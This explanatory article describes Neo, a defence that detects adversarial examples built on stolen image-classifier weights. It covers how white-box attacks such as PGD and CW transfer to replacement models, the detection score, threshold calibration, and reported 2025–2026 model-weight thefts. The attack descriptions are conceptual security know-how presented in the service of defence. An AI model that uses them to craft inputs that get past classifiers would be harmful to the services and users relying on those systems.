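# Detecting adversarial examples after an attacker has breached several models

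## Why does a stolen model endanger its replacement?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial examples are easiest to build with a copy of the model, and copies leak through server break-ins, dishonest employees and compromised suppliers. An owner who discovers the leak can replace the model, but adversarial examples built on the stolen one often fool its replacement too.

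*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proposed Neo, a system that pairs each replacement for a stolen model with a filter that checks every input and flags suspected adversarial examples. Each further theft gives the attacker more to work with, so the filter catches fewer adversarial examples.

### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, or labels. The classifiers here are deep neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given an image, the network computes a probability for each label and predicts the most probable one.

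Training measures a network's error with a loss, a number that grows as the network's output fits a given label worse. Neo uses the negative log-likelihood. If the network gives label y the probability p, the loss on y is −ln p. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The training algorithm goes through labelled examples and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the correct labels.

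An attacker can run much the same calculation but keep the parameters fixed and change the input, so as to lower the loss on a chosen wrong label. The attacker starts from a clean input x and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier assign x + δ the chosen label, while the distance between x and x + δ stays below a set budget. The search relies on the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and anyone who has the parameters can compute it. Having the parameters is called white-box access. An attacker without it can still send the service many queries, or train an imitation of the model and attack that, but Shan and colleagues regard these methods as weaker and existing defences against them as reasonable.

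The main tests of Neo use three white-box attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated small gradient steps on the input while keeping the change to every pixel under a cap. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, jointly minimises the size of the change and the loss on the target label. EAD, the elastic-net attack, is a variant of CW that measures the change by a weighted mix of the sum of the absolute pixel changes and their Euclidean length.

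Researchers have tried for years to build classifiers that withstand adversarial examples, but attackers have broken most defences after studying them. Shan and colleagues cite one paper that broke thirteen defences, using an attack tailored to each. Two approaches have held up better. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, but it takes a lot of computation and loses some accuracy on clean inputs. Certified defences are mathematically proven to work, but only against very small changes, and they do not scale to larger networks. Shan and colleagues conclude that the owner of a leaked model can no longer trust its results.

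### Why the replacement shares the weakness

An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was built on. In the Neo experiments, the three attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on average against the stolen versions. With the filter switched off, they still succeeded 86.6% of the time against the next version, even though the researchers had trained it from scratch with extra data to set it apart.

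The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar decision surfaces, the boundaries in the input space where the predicted label changes. A small change that moves an image across the boundary in one model therefore tends to do the same in another. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same University of Chicago group, draws on earlier studies that explain this transfer more precisely. Transfer is high when the two models' gradients point in similar directions and the loss surface varies little, and it rises with the similarity of their learned features.

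Simple remedies disappoint for the same reason. An owner can retrain from different random starting parameters or shuffle the order of the training examples, but the data stay the same and the resulting models tend to be similar. A different network architecture may help somewhat, but only a few architectures perform well on a hard task, and two of them are not guaranteed to differ in ways that matter to an attacker. Some methods train a group of models together to have different weaknesses. Ding and colleagues note a reported transfer rate of 79% between pairs in a group of five models trained with one such method, DVERGE. These methods also require the owner to fix the number of models beforehand, without knowing how many breaches will occur.

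Training the replacement on new data would not fully remove the danger, because adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on different datasets. New data can also be hard to collect. A face-recognition service may be able to gather it, though at some expense, but in medicine this is often not feasible. The skin-lesion dataset HAM10000 holds 10,015 images, which its curators took 20 years to collect from two sites, in Austria and Australia. Each image has to match a specific pathology, be stripped of identifying details under privacy law, and be handled by certified physicians. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of genomic and image data on tumours, had taken 17 years and $500 million by 2022. Ding and colleagues also cite content moderation, where the training images show extreme violence or the abuse of minors and are very hard to obtain lawfully.

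The owner therefore has to train the replacement on the old data. Neo adds hidden data, secret extra images unrelated to the task, with a different selection for each version. The filter checks for signs that an input suits a stolen version better than it suits the new one.

### Repeated breaches

Here, a breach means that an attacker gains white-box access to the deployed model and everything stored with it. The owner deploys version 1 without a filter because nothing has leaked yet. After an attacker breaches version 1, the owner retires it and deploys version 2 with a filter against attacks built on version 1. The attacker then breaches version 2 and gets its filter too, so version 3 needs a filter against attacks built on version 1, version 2, or both at once. An attack optimised against several models at once is an ensemble attack, and every breach adds one model to the attacker's ensemble.

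Shan and colleagues divide the knowledge between the two sides as follows.

| | Attacker after breach number i | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 1 to i and their filters | Full copies | Full copies |
| Live version i + 1 and its filter | Limited queries, answered with a label | Full copies |
| Training data for the task | About 10% | All of it, kept offline after a breach |
| Hidden data | None | All of it, kept offline |
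| How the recovery system works | Known, in the tests with informed attackers | Known |
| Which attack is in use | Known | Unknown |

On most rows this is generous to the attacker, which is sound practice for a security test. The first row is also fairly plausible. Neo's filter runs each input through all the retired versions, so they are kept on the same server as the live one. A thief who first breaks in when version 5 is in service also gets versions 1 to 4. The worst case therefore requires only one successful intrusion late in the sequence.

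Ding and colleagues also consider "highly cautious" attackers, who use an input against the live version only if it fools every stolen one. Attackers can check this on the stolen copies without querying the live version.

Other assumptions favour the owner. One is that the service is proprietary and no close relative of the model is available elsewhere. This assumption fails if the owner has lightly adapted a publicly downloadable model, because an attacker could start from the public original without stealing anything.

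The scheme depends most on the assumption that the owner notices each breach. Until then, the owner does not retire the stolen model, deploy a new version or add a filter. Ding and colleagues defend the assumption on two grounds. First, computer security researchers have worked for decades on intrusion detection and on logs that record access to particular files. Second, a classifier is usually part of a larger system, so an attacker who uses a stolen model to cause harm downstream leaves errors that investigators can trace back to the model. The second ground is a substantial concession, because the owner then learns of the breach only after an attack has worked at least once.

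### Model thefts in 2025 and 2026

Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, offer a check on these assumptions. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, intruders used the company's internal credentials to reach customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says the company later found that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* also lists certain customers' datasets and model weights (the bulk of a network's parameters) among the compromised material. The second breach came through an outside cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing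 info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October and accessed more datasets and other AI-related data.

The timing matters more here than the amount stolen. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of Fireworks's bulletins, writes that the company's first public notice, on 9 October, confirmed access to internal secrets but reported no sign that model data had leaked. The company acknowledged the loss of unfinished model weights in a notice on 9 November. Fireworks thus noticed the first intrusion quickly but took about a month to confirm publicly that it involved models. It detected the second intrusion on the day it happened.

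Customers learned of the breach later still. Uber heard of the incident on 9 October. Notion, a workplace software company that had used Fireworks for classification and other tasks, says it was notified on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that customer data might have been accessed. If a stolen model is a live classifier, its owner would keep serving it during such a gap, with no filter against attacks built on it. Those attacks would then succeed at a rate closer to the 97.2% that Shan and colleagues measured on stolen versions than to the rate with any recovery system in place.

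The theft of datasets together with weights also casts some doubt on the 10% figure, because thieves who find training data on the same machines may hold more of it than the tests allow for. However, the weights were unfinished, and the thieves seem to have wanted money. 杨 describes intruders seeking access tokens for AI models to resell on an underground market. The published accounts include no reports of adversarial examples built on the stolen weights.

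In an earlier, less certain case, the ransomware group Everest claimed in December 2025 to have taken a terabyte of data connected with the electronics maker ASUS. ASUS told the press that hackers had struck one of its suppliers and that the incident affected some camera source code for its phones. Cyber Daily reports that the group's own list of stolen data also included AI models and their weights. Hackread's *Everest Ransomware Claims ASUS Breach and 1TB Data Theft* describes the same items in the material that the group released as proof, along with segmentation modules, which divide an image into its parts. ASUS's statement does not mention models, so the claim that they were stolen rests on the hackers' evidence. Everest then put the entire dataset online, according to Hackread's *Everest Ransomware Leaks 1TB of Stolen ASUS Data*. Publishing a stolen model gives white-box access to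 anyone who downloads it, so its owner has to plan for attackers of every skill level.

### How to count a recovery

Two of the four measures that recur in the evidence are the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that the filter wrongly flags, and the detection rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that it flags. Shan and colleagues call the detection rate the filter success rate. It must cover only attacks that fool the new version. Neo's filter ignores attacks that fail to transfer, so if they counted, the Neo study could not report a detection rate above 99% after one breach.

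End-to-end attack success is the share of attack inputs that both fool the new version and pass the filter. If a share t of the inputs fools the new version (the transfer rate) and the filter catches a share d of those, end-to-end success is t × (1 − d). At the measured transfer rate of 86.6%, the filter must catch about 77% of the inputs that transfer to limit end-to-end success to 20%.

The fourth measure, the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), is how many breaches a system can undergo before the end-to-end attack success rate exceeds a set limit. If the NBR is 0, the first replacement exceeds the limit. If it is 5, the replacement deployed after the fifth breach stays within the limit, but the one deployed after the sixth does not. Shan and colleagues set the limit at 20% and report average NBRs of roughly 7 to 11 for Neo. The averages are fractional because they come from repeated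 trials, each using stolen versions drawn at random from a pool of 100.

They give two reasons for setting the limit on attack success at 20%. The first is that classifiers often mislabel close to 20% of clean inputs anyway, for example on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of everyday images. Their accuracy figures support this only in part. Neo's versions mislabel about 22% of clean ImageNet pictures and 17% of skin lesions, but under 9% of CIFAR10 pictures and 0.7% of faces. For the face-recognition task, which simulates a security screening, the limit is nearly 30 times the ordinary error rate. The comparison is doubtful even for ImageNet, because an ordinary error produces whichever label the model confuses with the right one, whereas a targeted attack produces the label the attacker wants.

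The second reason is that an attacker whose success rate is below the 20% limit needs at least five attempts on average for one success. This is true, but it gives many services little protection. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.2, the chance of at least one success after n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 67% after five and 89% after ten. To keep the combined chance over ten attempts to 20%, an owner would need a limit of about 2.2% per attempt. Someone who wants to get one prohibited picture past a moderation system can upload ten variants in a few minutes. Someone at a face scanner by a guarded door may get only one try, which keeps their overall chance of success closer to 20%.

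Attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because variants of the same picture tend to fail together, and this lowers the 89%. The owner can also lock an account at its first flag. In a system exactly at the limit, with 86.6% transfer and 77% detection, the attacker then gets through before being locked out only about 23% of the time. But the main Neo results assume a false-positive rate of 5%, and at that rate an honest user who sends ten clean inputs has a 40% chance of being locked out. An owner who relies on lockouts therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate, which makes the filter miss more attacks.

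NBR also reduces the curve of attack success across breaches to one number. Two systems that both cross 20% at the eighth breach have the same NBR, even if one let through 1% of attacks after the seventh breach and the other 19%. Shan and colleagues let each owner set the limit according to their needs, and an owner who chooses a stricter limit can expect a lower NBR than the published figures.

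## How does a filter recognise an attack built on a stolen model?

An attacker can keep adjusting an image until a stolen model gives the wrong label with near certainty, but cannot adjust it against the private replacement in the same way. If the image also fools the replacement, the replacement is usually less certain of the wrong label. A clean image has not been adjusted to fit either model, and both models learned the task from the same data, so their losses on it should be similar. Neo's filter compares the two models' losses on each input and flags the input if the stolen model's loss is much lower.

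### The gap between the two models

Shan and colleagues picture the loss on the attacker's target label as a landscape, where each position is a possible input and the height is the loss. An attacker with version 1 changes an input until it reaches the bottom of a valley. Version 2 performs the same task, so it has a similar valley, but its extra training data have shifted the valley slightly. The same input is now partway up the slope, though its loss may still be low enough for version 2 to predict the target label. Shan and colleagues call this overfitting, a word that usually describes a model that fits its training examples better than new ones.

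Shan and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR10 with 500 clean test images and adversarial examples made from them on a single breached version. For the clean images, the loss on the new version minus the loss on the breached one centred on 0 and stayed below 0.5. The difference was consistently higher for all three attacks, and was 1.62 for PGD. CW and EAD, which they consider more powerful, produced an even larger difference. This fits the explanation, because an attack that minimises the loss more thoroughly on the breached version should widen the gap between the two versions.

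Evidence from outside the Neo project also supports this, though less directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) covers attacks that change ten bytes of a malicious file so that a detector lets it through. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time when attackers had white-box access to the detector, and 35% of the time when they had only a model retrained from a different random seed. This comparison measures how many attacks transfer, whereas Neo's filter depends on a gap among the attacks that do transfer.

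Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, come closer to measuring that gap. They built attacks on one image classifier, Inception-v3, and tried them on seven others. The worse the attacks fitted a model, the less often they succeeded against it. But they treat overfitting as an obstacle that attackers can reduce by looking for wide, flat regions where a small shift changes the loss very little. Neo therefore relies on a tendency that better attack methods can weaken.

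The gap can also shrink when the two models are closely related. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied speech recognisers that organisations make by fine-tuning a public model, or training it further, on their own recordings. Attacks built on the public model raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, and were often nearly as strong as white-box attacks. In Neo, the owner trains each version from scratch, so no version is fine-tuned from another.

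### Training a version on hidden data

Each new version must classify clean inputs accurately but have a different loss landscape from earlier versions away from those inputs. There must also be too many possible versions for an attacker to try them all.

Shan and colleagues illustrate their method with CIFAR10 and an unrelated dataset of traffic-sign pictures. The owner might add stop signs to the training images for the label "cat" and a different sign to those for "ship". The network has no label for signs, so it learns to label a stop sign "cat". The owner uses other signs for the next version. Users who send the expected kinds of pictures should notice almost no difference, but the region of inputs that the network labels "cat" has a different shape in each version.

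Every label gets its own set of hidden data. If the same stop signs appeared under several labels, the network would have no consistent answer to learn, which could destabilise training. A task with 1,000 labels therefore needs 1,000 sets per version. The owner can reuse a set under a different label in another version, because the new pairing changes the network differently.

The training algorithm looks for the parameters θ that minimise

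(sum of ℓ(y, F_θ(x)) over the task data) + λ × (sum of ℓ(l, F_θ(x)) over the hidden data for every label l).

Here F_θ(x) is the network's output for the input x, and ℓ is the negative log-likelihood. In the first sum, y is the correct label of a task image, and in the second sum, l is the label the owner assigned to a hidden image. The weight λ controls how much the hidden data count, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

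In the experiments, the hidden images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Similar lists give similar pictures. Shan and colleagues used a GAN trained on photographs of celebrities, which turns 512 numbers into a face. For each set of hidden data, they picked a random centre, a list whose numbers all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and drew many lists around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The GAN turned these into faces that were similar but not identical. The informed attackers in the tests also had the GAN, but not the centres or labels that the owner chose for each set.

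One of the four test tasks is face recognition, where the hidden data differ from the task data only in showing faces of people who do not exist. The method worked on that task as well, which suggests that the hidden data need not be as unrelated to the task data as faces are to skin lesions.

Shan and colleagues tested how different two sets of hidden data must be by training pairs of versions on data from almost the same centre. They measured the distance between two centres by adding up the absolute differences between their 512 numbers, up to a maximum of 512. The filter caught more than 98% of attacks once the distance exceeded 0.4. If the owner draws each number evenly from the allowed range, two random centres are about 171 apart on average, so the owner is very unlikely to draw a pair that is too close. The filter caught some attacks even when both versions had exactly the same hidden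 data, because small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic left the two networks slightly different.

Shan and colleagues estimate that the GAN can supply at least 2⁵¹² sets, so an owner will never run out and an attacker cannot find the next set by trying them all. However, the 98% figure comes from a test with one breach, and a large supply does not prevent an attacker from combining several stolen versions.

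Random hidden data also do not stop attacks from transferring. Ding and colleagues point out that Neo is not designed to reduce transfer, which stays high (90%, for example) as more versions leak. They explain why using a simplified case with two labels and one hidden data point per version. Two randomly placed points have a 50% chance of falling on the same side of an axis, and when they do, attacks transfer readily. Ding and colleagues therefore choose the hidden data by optimisation. In Neo, the hidden data mainly make attacks recognisable, and the filter has to stop them.

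### The cost in accuracy

Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions for each task and compared their average accuracy on clean inputs with that of a standard model.

| Task | Standard model | Neo versions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| Skin lesions | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| Face recognition | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 78.5% | 77.9% |

The largest reported loss in accuracy on clean images is 0.6 percentage points, although the reported CIFAR10 figures differ by 0.7. Either figure means at most seven additional errors per 1,000 images. Accuracy also varies little between versions, with standard deviations of 0.5 points or less, so an owner does not risk deploying an unusually poor one. TRS, a method that trains a group of models together, did much worse in the same study, with accuracies of 84% on CIFAR10 and 68% on ImageNet.

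These figures exclude clean inputs that the filter wrongly flags. At the 5% false-positive rate in the main tests, these false positives outnumber the additional errors by at least seven to one.

The breached versions in the tests came from the same pool of 100 as the new ones, so even version 1 had hidden data. If an owner adopts Neo only after the first theft, the stolen model has no hidden data. The filter may work just as well in that case, since the new version still differs from the stolen one, but the main tests did not cover it. To rely on the protection measured in the tests, an owner would need to add hidden data from the start and accept the small loss of accuracy before any breach.

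### Mixing the features of task data and hidden data

A network computes intermediate values, called features, before it produces an answer. Hidden data are of limited use if the network learns separate regions of features for the task images and the hidden images. An attacker could then work only in the task region, which the versions largely share, and avoid most of what makes the stolen version distinctive. The resulting attack would fit the replacement nearly as well as it fits the stolen version.

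Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, observed such a split while studying watermarks, which are secret inputs with unusual answers that an owner trains into a model to identify stolen copies. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, some of which they had marked with a white square and relabelled. The marked digits activated fewer units of the network than the ordinary digits did, and different ones. A thief who copies such a model by querying it with ordinary digits gets a model that can classify digits but lacks the watermark.

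To prevent a split, Neo also adds the soft nearest neighbour loss to the training objective. This loss measures how far groups of data overlap in the network's features. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) explains it in terms of picking a random neighbour for each data point, with closer points more likely to be picked. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour belongs to the same group as the point. In Neo's form, a neighbour at distance d has the weight e^(−d²), so the loss for one point is −ln(S/A), where S is the total weight of the other points in its group and A is the total weight of all other points. The loss is close to 0 when the groups are well separated, because S then nearly equals A, and it is higher when they overlap.

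The loss term's effect on the hidden data depends on how inputs are grouped. Shan and colleagues write that the term penalises differences between the features of inputs in the same class. This suggests that each label forms one group, containing both its task images and its hidden images, and that lowering the loss during training makes the features within that group more similar.

A result from Frosst and colleagues suggests that this may not be enough. When they lowered the loss for classes that each began as two separate clusters, the two clusters stayed apart, because the loss requires only that each point lie closer to its own class than to the others. The task images and hidden images that share a label could likewise form two separate clusters.

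Jia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating watermarked and ordinary inputs as two groups and raising the loss, which makes the groups overlap. Copies stolen from their models still lost most of the watermarks, but they kept the secret answers for more than 38% on average, compared with less than 10% at best for a baseline method. Shan and colleagues report no comparison of Neo with and without the term, so its contribution to the filter's success is unclear.

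### The detection score

When an input x arrives, the new version predicts a label y. The filter also runs x through every breached version and computes

Δmax(x) = the largest value, over all breached versions j, of ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(F_j(x), y).

The filter flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. The owner sets this threshold using only clean inputs, so the owner needs no attack samples and does not have to guess which method the attacker will use.

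Suppose versions 1 to 3 have leaked and version 4 is in service. A user sends a clean picture of a cat, and version 4 predicts "cat". An attacker sends another cat picture, altered using version 2 to be classified as a dog, and version 4 predicts "dog". The probabilities below are invented.

| Version | Clean image: probability of "cat" | Loss | Loss difference | Adversarial image: probability of "dog" | Loss | Loss difference |
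|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (new) | 0.95 | 0.05 | | 0.40 | 0.92 | |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.05 | −0.13 |

The clean image scores 0.02 and the adversarial image 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags only the adversarial image. Taking the maximum matters because the attacker used a single stolen version. The average of the three differences is 0.37, which is below the threshold.

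A simpler filter that ignored the old versions and flagged every input with a high loss on the new version would also flag many honest users, because some clean pictures are blurred or ambiguous. A blurred picture of a cat might have a loss of 1.2 on the new version, but its losses on the old versions would probably be high too. If they were about 1.1, the score would be only 0.1.

The comparison also limits what the filter can catch. A loss is never negative, so the score cannot exceed the loss on the new version. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter cannot flag an input if the new version gives its label a probability above 61%. This spares most clean inputs, but it also lets through any attack whose wrong label gets such a high probability. Neo works only if such attacks are rare, which seems to be the case after one breach. If the PGD score of 1.62 on CIFAR10 follows the definition above,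 the new version typically gave the wrong label a probability of at most 20%, barely enough to rank first among ten labels.

Attacks that fail to transfer get a negative score. Suppose the attacker's altered picture of a cat does not fool version 4, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, a loss of 0.36. Version 2 gives "dog" a probability close to 1 and "cat" only 0.0005, a loss of 7.60. The difference is 0.36 − 7.60 = −7.24. Versions that the attack did not fool may give values near 0, but these are also too low for an alarm. The filter lets the picture through, and the user gets the right answer.

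Shan and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their printed inequality for failed attacks shows the new version's loss as larger. That is correct when the loss is calculated for the label the attacker wanted, but the score uses the label the new version predicts.

An owner can look for failed attacks by checking for inputs that the versions label differently. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) used such disagreement to detect attacks, since two different networks tend to make different mistakes on the same attack. Disagreement alone would not be enough after a breach, because the dangerous inputs are those to which the stolen and new versions give the same wrong label. For these, Neo has to compare how strongly each version supports that label. Two versions can also disagree about a difficult clean picture, so a mismatch is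 only a hint of an attack.

### The theorem for one leaked model

Shan and colleagues support the score with a theorem about one leaked model, F, and its replacement, G. By this theorem, if an attack built on F transfers to G, its loss difference will exceed a minimum value, T, with probability p.

The analysis simplifies both models to straight lines near the attack. F outputs ax + b_F and G outputs ax + b_G, where x is a single number. The lines have the same slope a, and the distance between them is D = b_G − b_F, assumed to be positive. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the target y. The attacker has optimised x on F until its loss there is at most γ. The attack transfers if its loss on G is at most γ′, which is much larger than γ because the attacker could not optimise on G.

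The result takes only a few steps to derive. Let e be F's error on the attack, the amount by which its output exceeds the target. Because the squared error is at most γ, e lies between −√γ and √γ. G's output is higher by D, so its error is e + D. The loss difference is

(e + D)² − e² = D(D + 2e).

Shan and colleagues assume that attacks are spread uniformly over the allowed range. In that case, e exceeds √γ(1 − 2p) with probability p. Putting this value into the loss difference gives

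T = D(D + 2√γ − 4√γ·p).

For p = 1, which covers every attack in the range, the bound is D(D − 2√γ).

In their numerical case, p is 0.95 and γ′/γ is 25, so √γ′ = 5√γ. They set D to √γ′ − √γ, or 4√γ, the largest offset at which every attack in the range still transfers. Then T = 4√γ × (4√γ + 2√γ − 3.8√γ) = 4 × 2.2 × γ = 8.8γ. If γ is 0.01, D is 0.4, and 95% of attacks have a loss difference above 0.088. The filter can tell these attacks from clean inputs if clean inputs have loss differences below that value.

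A smaller offset weakens the guarantee quickly. With γ still at 0.01 and p at 0.95, T is positive only if D exceeds 0.18. If D is 0.1, T is −0.008, and the theorem no longer guarantees that attacks can be separated from clean inputs.

The theorem also states that no attack transfers if D is greater than √γ′ − √γ, but the proof shows only that some of the possible attacks fail. With γ = 0.01 and γ′ = 0.25, the limit is 0.4, yet half of the attacks still transfer when D is 0.5. All of them fail only when D exceeds √γ′ + √γ, which is 0.6. The error only slightly weakens the case for the filter, because attacks that transfer at D = 0.5 have a loss difference of at least 0.15.

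The theorem's assumptions matter more. A straight line can approximate a smooth loss landscape over a short distance, but an image classifier takes thousands of numbers as input, and its landscape can slope differently in each direction. Shan and colleagues assume equal slopes because both models learn from the same task data, and they attribute the offset to the different hidden data. In real networks, different hidden data will change the slopes too. The theorem also uses the squared error, whereas the filter uses the negative log-likelihood, so an owner cannot use 8.8γ as a threshold.

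The uniform spread is less of a problem. An attacker who optimises thoroughly ends up with e close to 0, where the loss difference is D², or 0.16 in the example with D = 0.4. An attacker who guessed the direction of the offset could choose e = −√γ, which would reduce the difference to 0.08. The bound for p = 1 covers that choice and stays positive as long as D is more than 2√γ.

Shan and colleagues also assume without proof that F and G have nearly the same loss on clean inputs. Two parallel lines would be offset on clean inputs too, so the straight-line picture can apply only near the attack. The theorem also does not link a particular choice of hidden data to a value of D. It explains why a large enough offset makes an attack visible, but experiments are needed to show whether hidden data produce such an offset in a real network.

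The theorem proves nothing about several leaked models. It sets no minimum for the loss difference that remains after an ensemble attack.

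## How is the alarm threshold tied to a fixed false-positive rate?

The cat example used an invented threshold of 0.5. In a real system, the owner decides what share of clean inputs the filter may wrongly flag, such as 5%, and then calculates the threshold that produces this rate. The threshold produces that rate only for the score and kind of traffic used to set it. The score changes after every breach, and the traffic can change at any time.

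### Calibration on clean inputs

The owner computes Δmax for each of a set of clean inputs that were not used to train the models, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile, which leaves 5% of the clean scores above it. With 1,000 scores, this is roughly the 950th. Shan and colleagues use validation images as the clean inputs.

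A threshold set on training images would be too low, and the filter would flag far more than 5% of users' pictures. Every version learns from the same task images, and networks usually fit their training images very closely, so the losses on those images and the differences between versions are all close to 0. The calibration inputs do not need correct labels, because the score uses the label that the new version predicts. The owner only needs to know that nobody has tampered with the inputs.

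The same procedure appears in conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, describes a version for detecting outliers. Given n clean scores and a target false-positive rate α, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The detector flags only scores above that threshold.

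With 500 clean scores and a target of 5%, k is 476. The next clean input's score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places when ranked with these 500. The detector flags the input only if its score is among the top 25, which has a probability of 25/501, or 4.99%. This probability does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. A useless detector can also have a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, but it would miss most attacks.

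The formula also sets a minimum number of clean inputs, which is 19 for a 5% false-positive target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no clean input's score is high enough to serve as the threshold.

The score must also take enough different values. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated several detectors of malicious and unwanted email for a false-positive rate of 1%. One detector asked the language model GPT-4o for a probability and got only ten different answers across the whole collection. The closest threshold that stayed within the target gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 56%. A looser threshold raised the detection rate to 89% but exceeded the target. Neo's score avoids this problem because losses vary continuously.

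### Why attacks play no part in calibration

The false-positive rate depends only on clean inputs, so it is the only error rate the owner can fix in advance. Attack samples would be a poor basis for the threshold because the attacker may use a different method.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) gives the same reason for calibrating a very different detector, SAEgis, on clean data alone. SAEgis protects models that take both images and text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct another model's intermediate values from a small number of active features. The researchers selected the 256 features that responded more strongly to adversarial images than to clean ones. The detector computes the average number of these features active in each part of an image and flags the image if that average exceeds the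 98th percentile for clean images, which corresponds to a target false-positive rate of 2%.

SAEgis needs adversarial images to select its features, so only its threshold is independent of attacks. Neo computes its score without adversarial images.

Calibrating the threshold on clean data does not guarantee a detection rate, which depends on how far the attack scores lie above the clean ones. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of an image classifier. Against a simple one-step attack on CIFAR10, it caught 87% of adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 58% at 1%. Neo's detection rate drops much less after a single breach. Its lowest rate across all tasks and attacks was 99.3% at a false-positive rate of 5% and 98.9% at 1%.

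### Recalibration after each breach

After each breach, the owner deploys a new version and adds the stolen one to the comparison. Because Δmax is the largest loss difference, adding stolen versions can raise it but never lower it. If the owner kept the old threshold, clean inputs would tend to set off the alarm more often.

Suppose the filter compared the new version with each of seven stolen versions in a separate test, and each test wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs. If the tests were independent, 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of clean inputs would pass all seven, and the filter would flag the other 30%. To keep the total at 5%, each test could flag only 1 − 0.95^(1/7), or about 0.73%, of clean inputs.

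| Stolen versions | Clean inputs flagged in total, at 5% per test | Rate per test for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 0.73% |

Neo sets the threshold at a percentile of the Δmax values for clean inputs, which already reflect the number of versions and any dependence between the comparisons. The owner therefore does not have to calculate a separate false-positive rate for each comparison.

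Shan and colleagues report that the threshold changes little in practice as more versions leak, because the loss differences of clean inputs stay small on each version. This is partly because the differences are correlated, since the new version's loss appears in all of them. If that loss is unusually high for a clean picture, all seven differences rise together. If each version's loss varies independently and equally around a typical value for the picture, any two differences have a correlation of 0.5. For normally distributed differences, seven tests at 5% each would then flag about 20% of clean inputs, compared with 30% if the differences were independent.

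The total false-positive rate is still four times the 5% target, so correlation alone cannot keep the threshold steady. The small size of the differences matters more. Under the same assumptions, the threshold must rise from 1.64 to 2.34 standard deviations above the average to bring the total back to 5%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that means raising it from 0.08 to 0.12. PGD attacks on CIFAR10 scored 1.62 after one breach, so this change would let very few of them escape. The owner still has to recalibrate because many more clean inputs lie close to the threshold.

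Real loss differences are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, since a few ambiguous pictures can have much larger values than the rest. But Δmax cannot exceed the new version's own loss, which limits how far the threshold can rise. Suppose the new version gives its predicted label a probability of at least 95% on 95% of clean inputs. The threshold for a 5% false-positive rate then cannot exceed about 0.05, however many versions have leaked. If the classifier is less confident and that minimum probability is only 60%, the limit rises to 0.51.

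Bista and colleagues advise owners to finalise the scoring model, then score a fresh set of clean calibration inputs before deploying. If an owner retrained the new version to improve its scores on the calibration inputs, those inputs would no longer represent the ones users send.

### How much the result depends on chance

The 4.99% figure is an average over all the sets of 500 clean inputs that the owner might have drawn, but the owner draws only one. If that set happens to contain few difficult pictures, the threshold will be too low, and the filter will flag too many clean inputs until the next recalibration.

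For a target rate α and n inputs, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the actual false-positive rate as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With a 5% target and 500 inputs, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95/502), or 0.97 percentage points, so the actual rate will usually be between about 3% and 7%.

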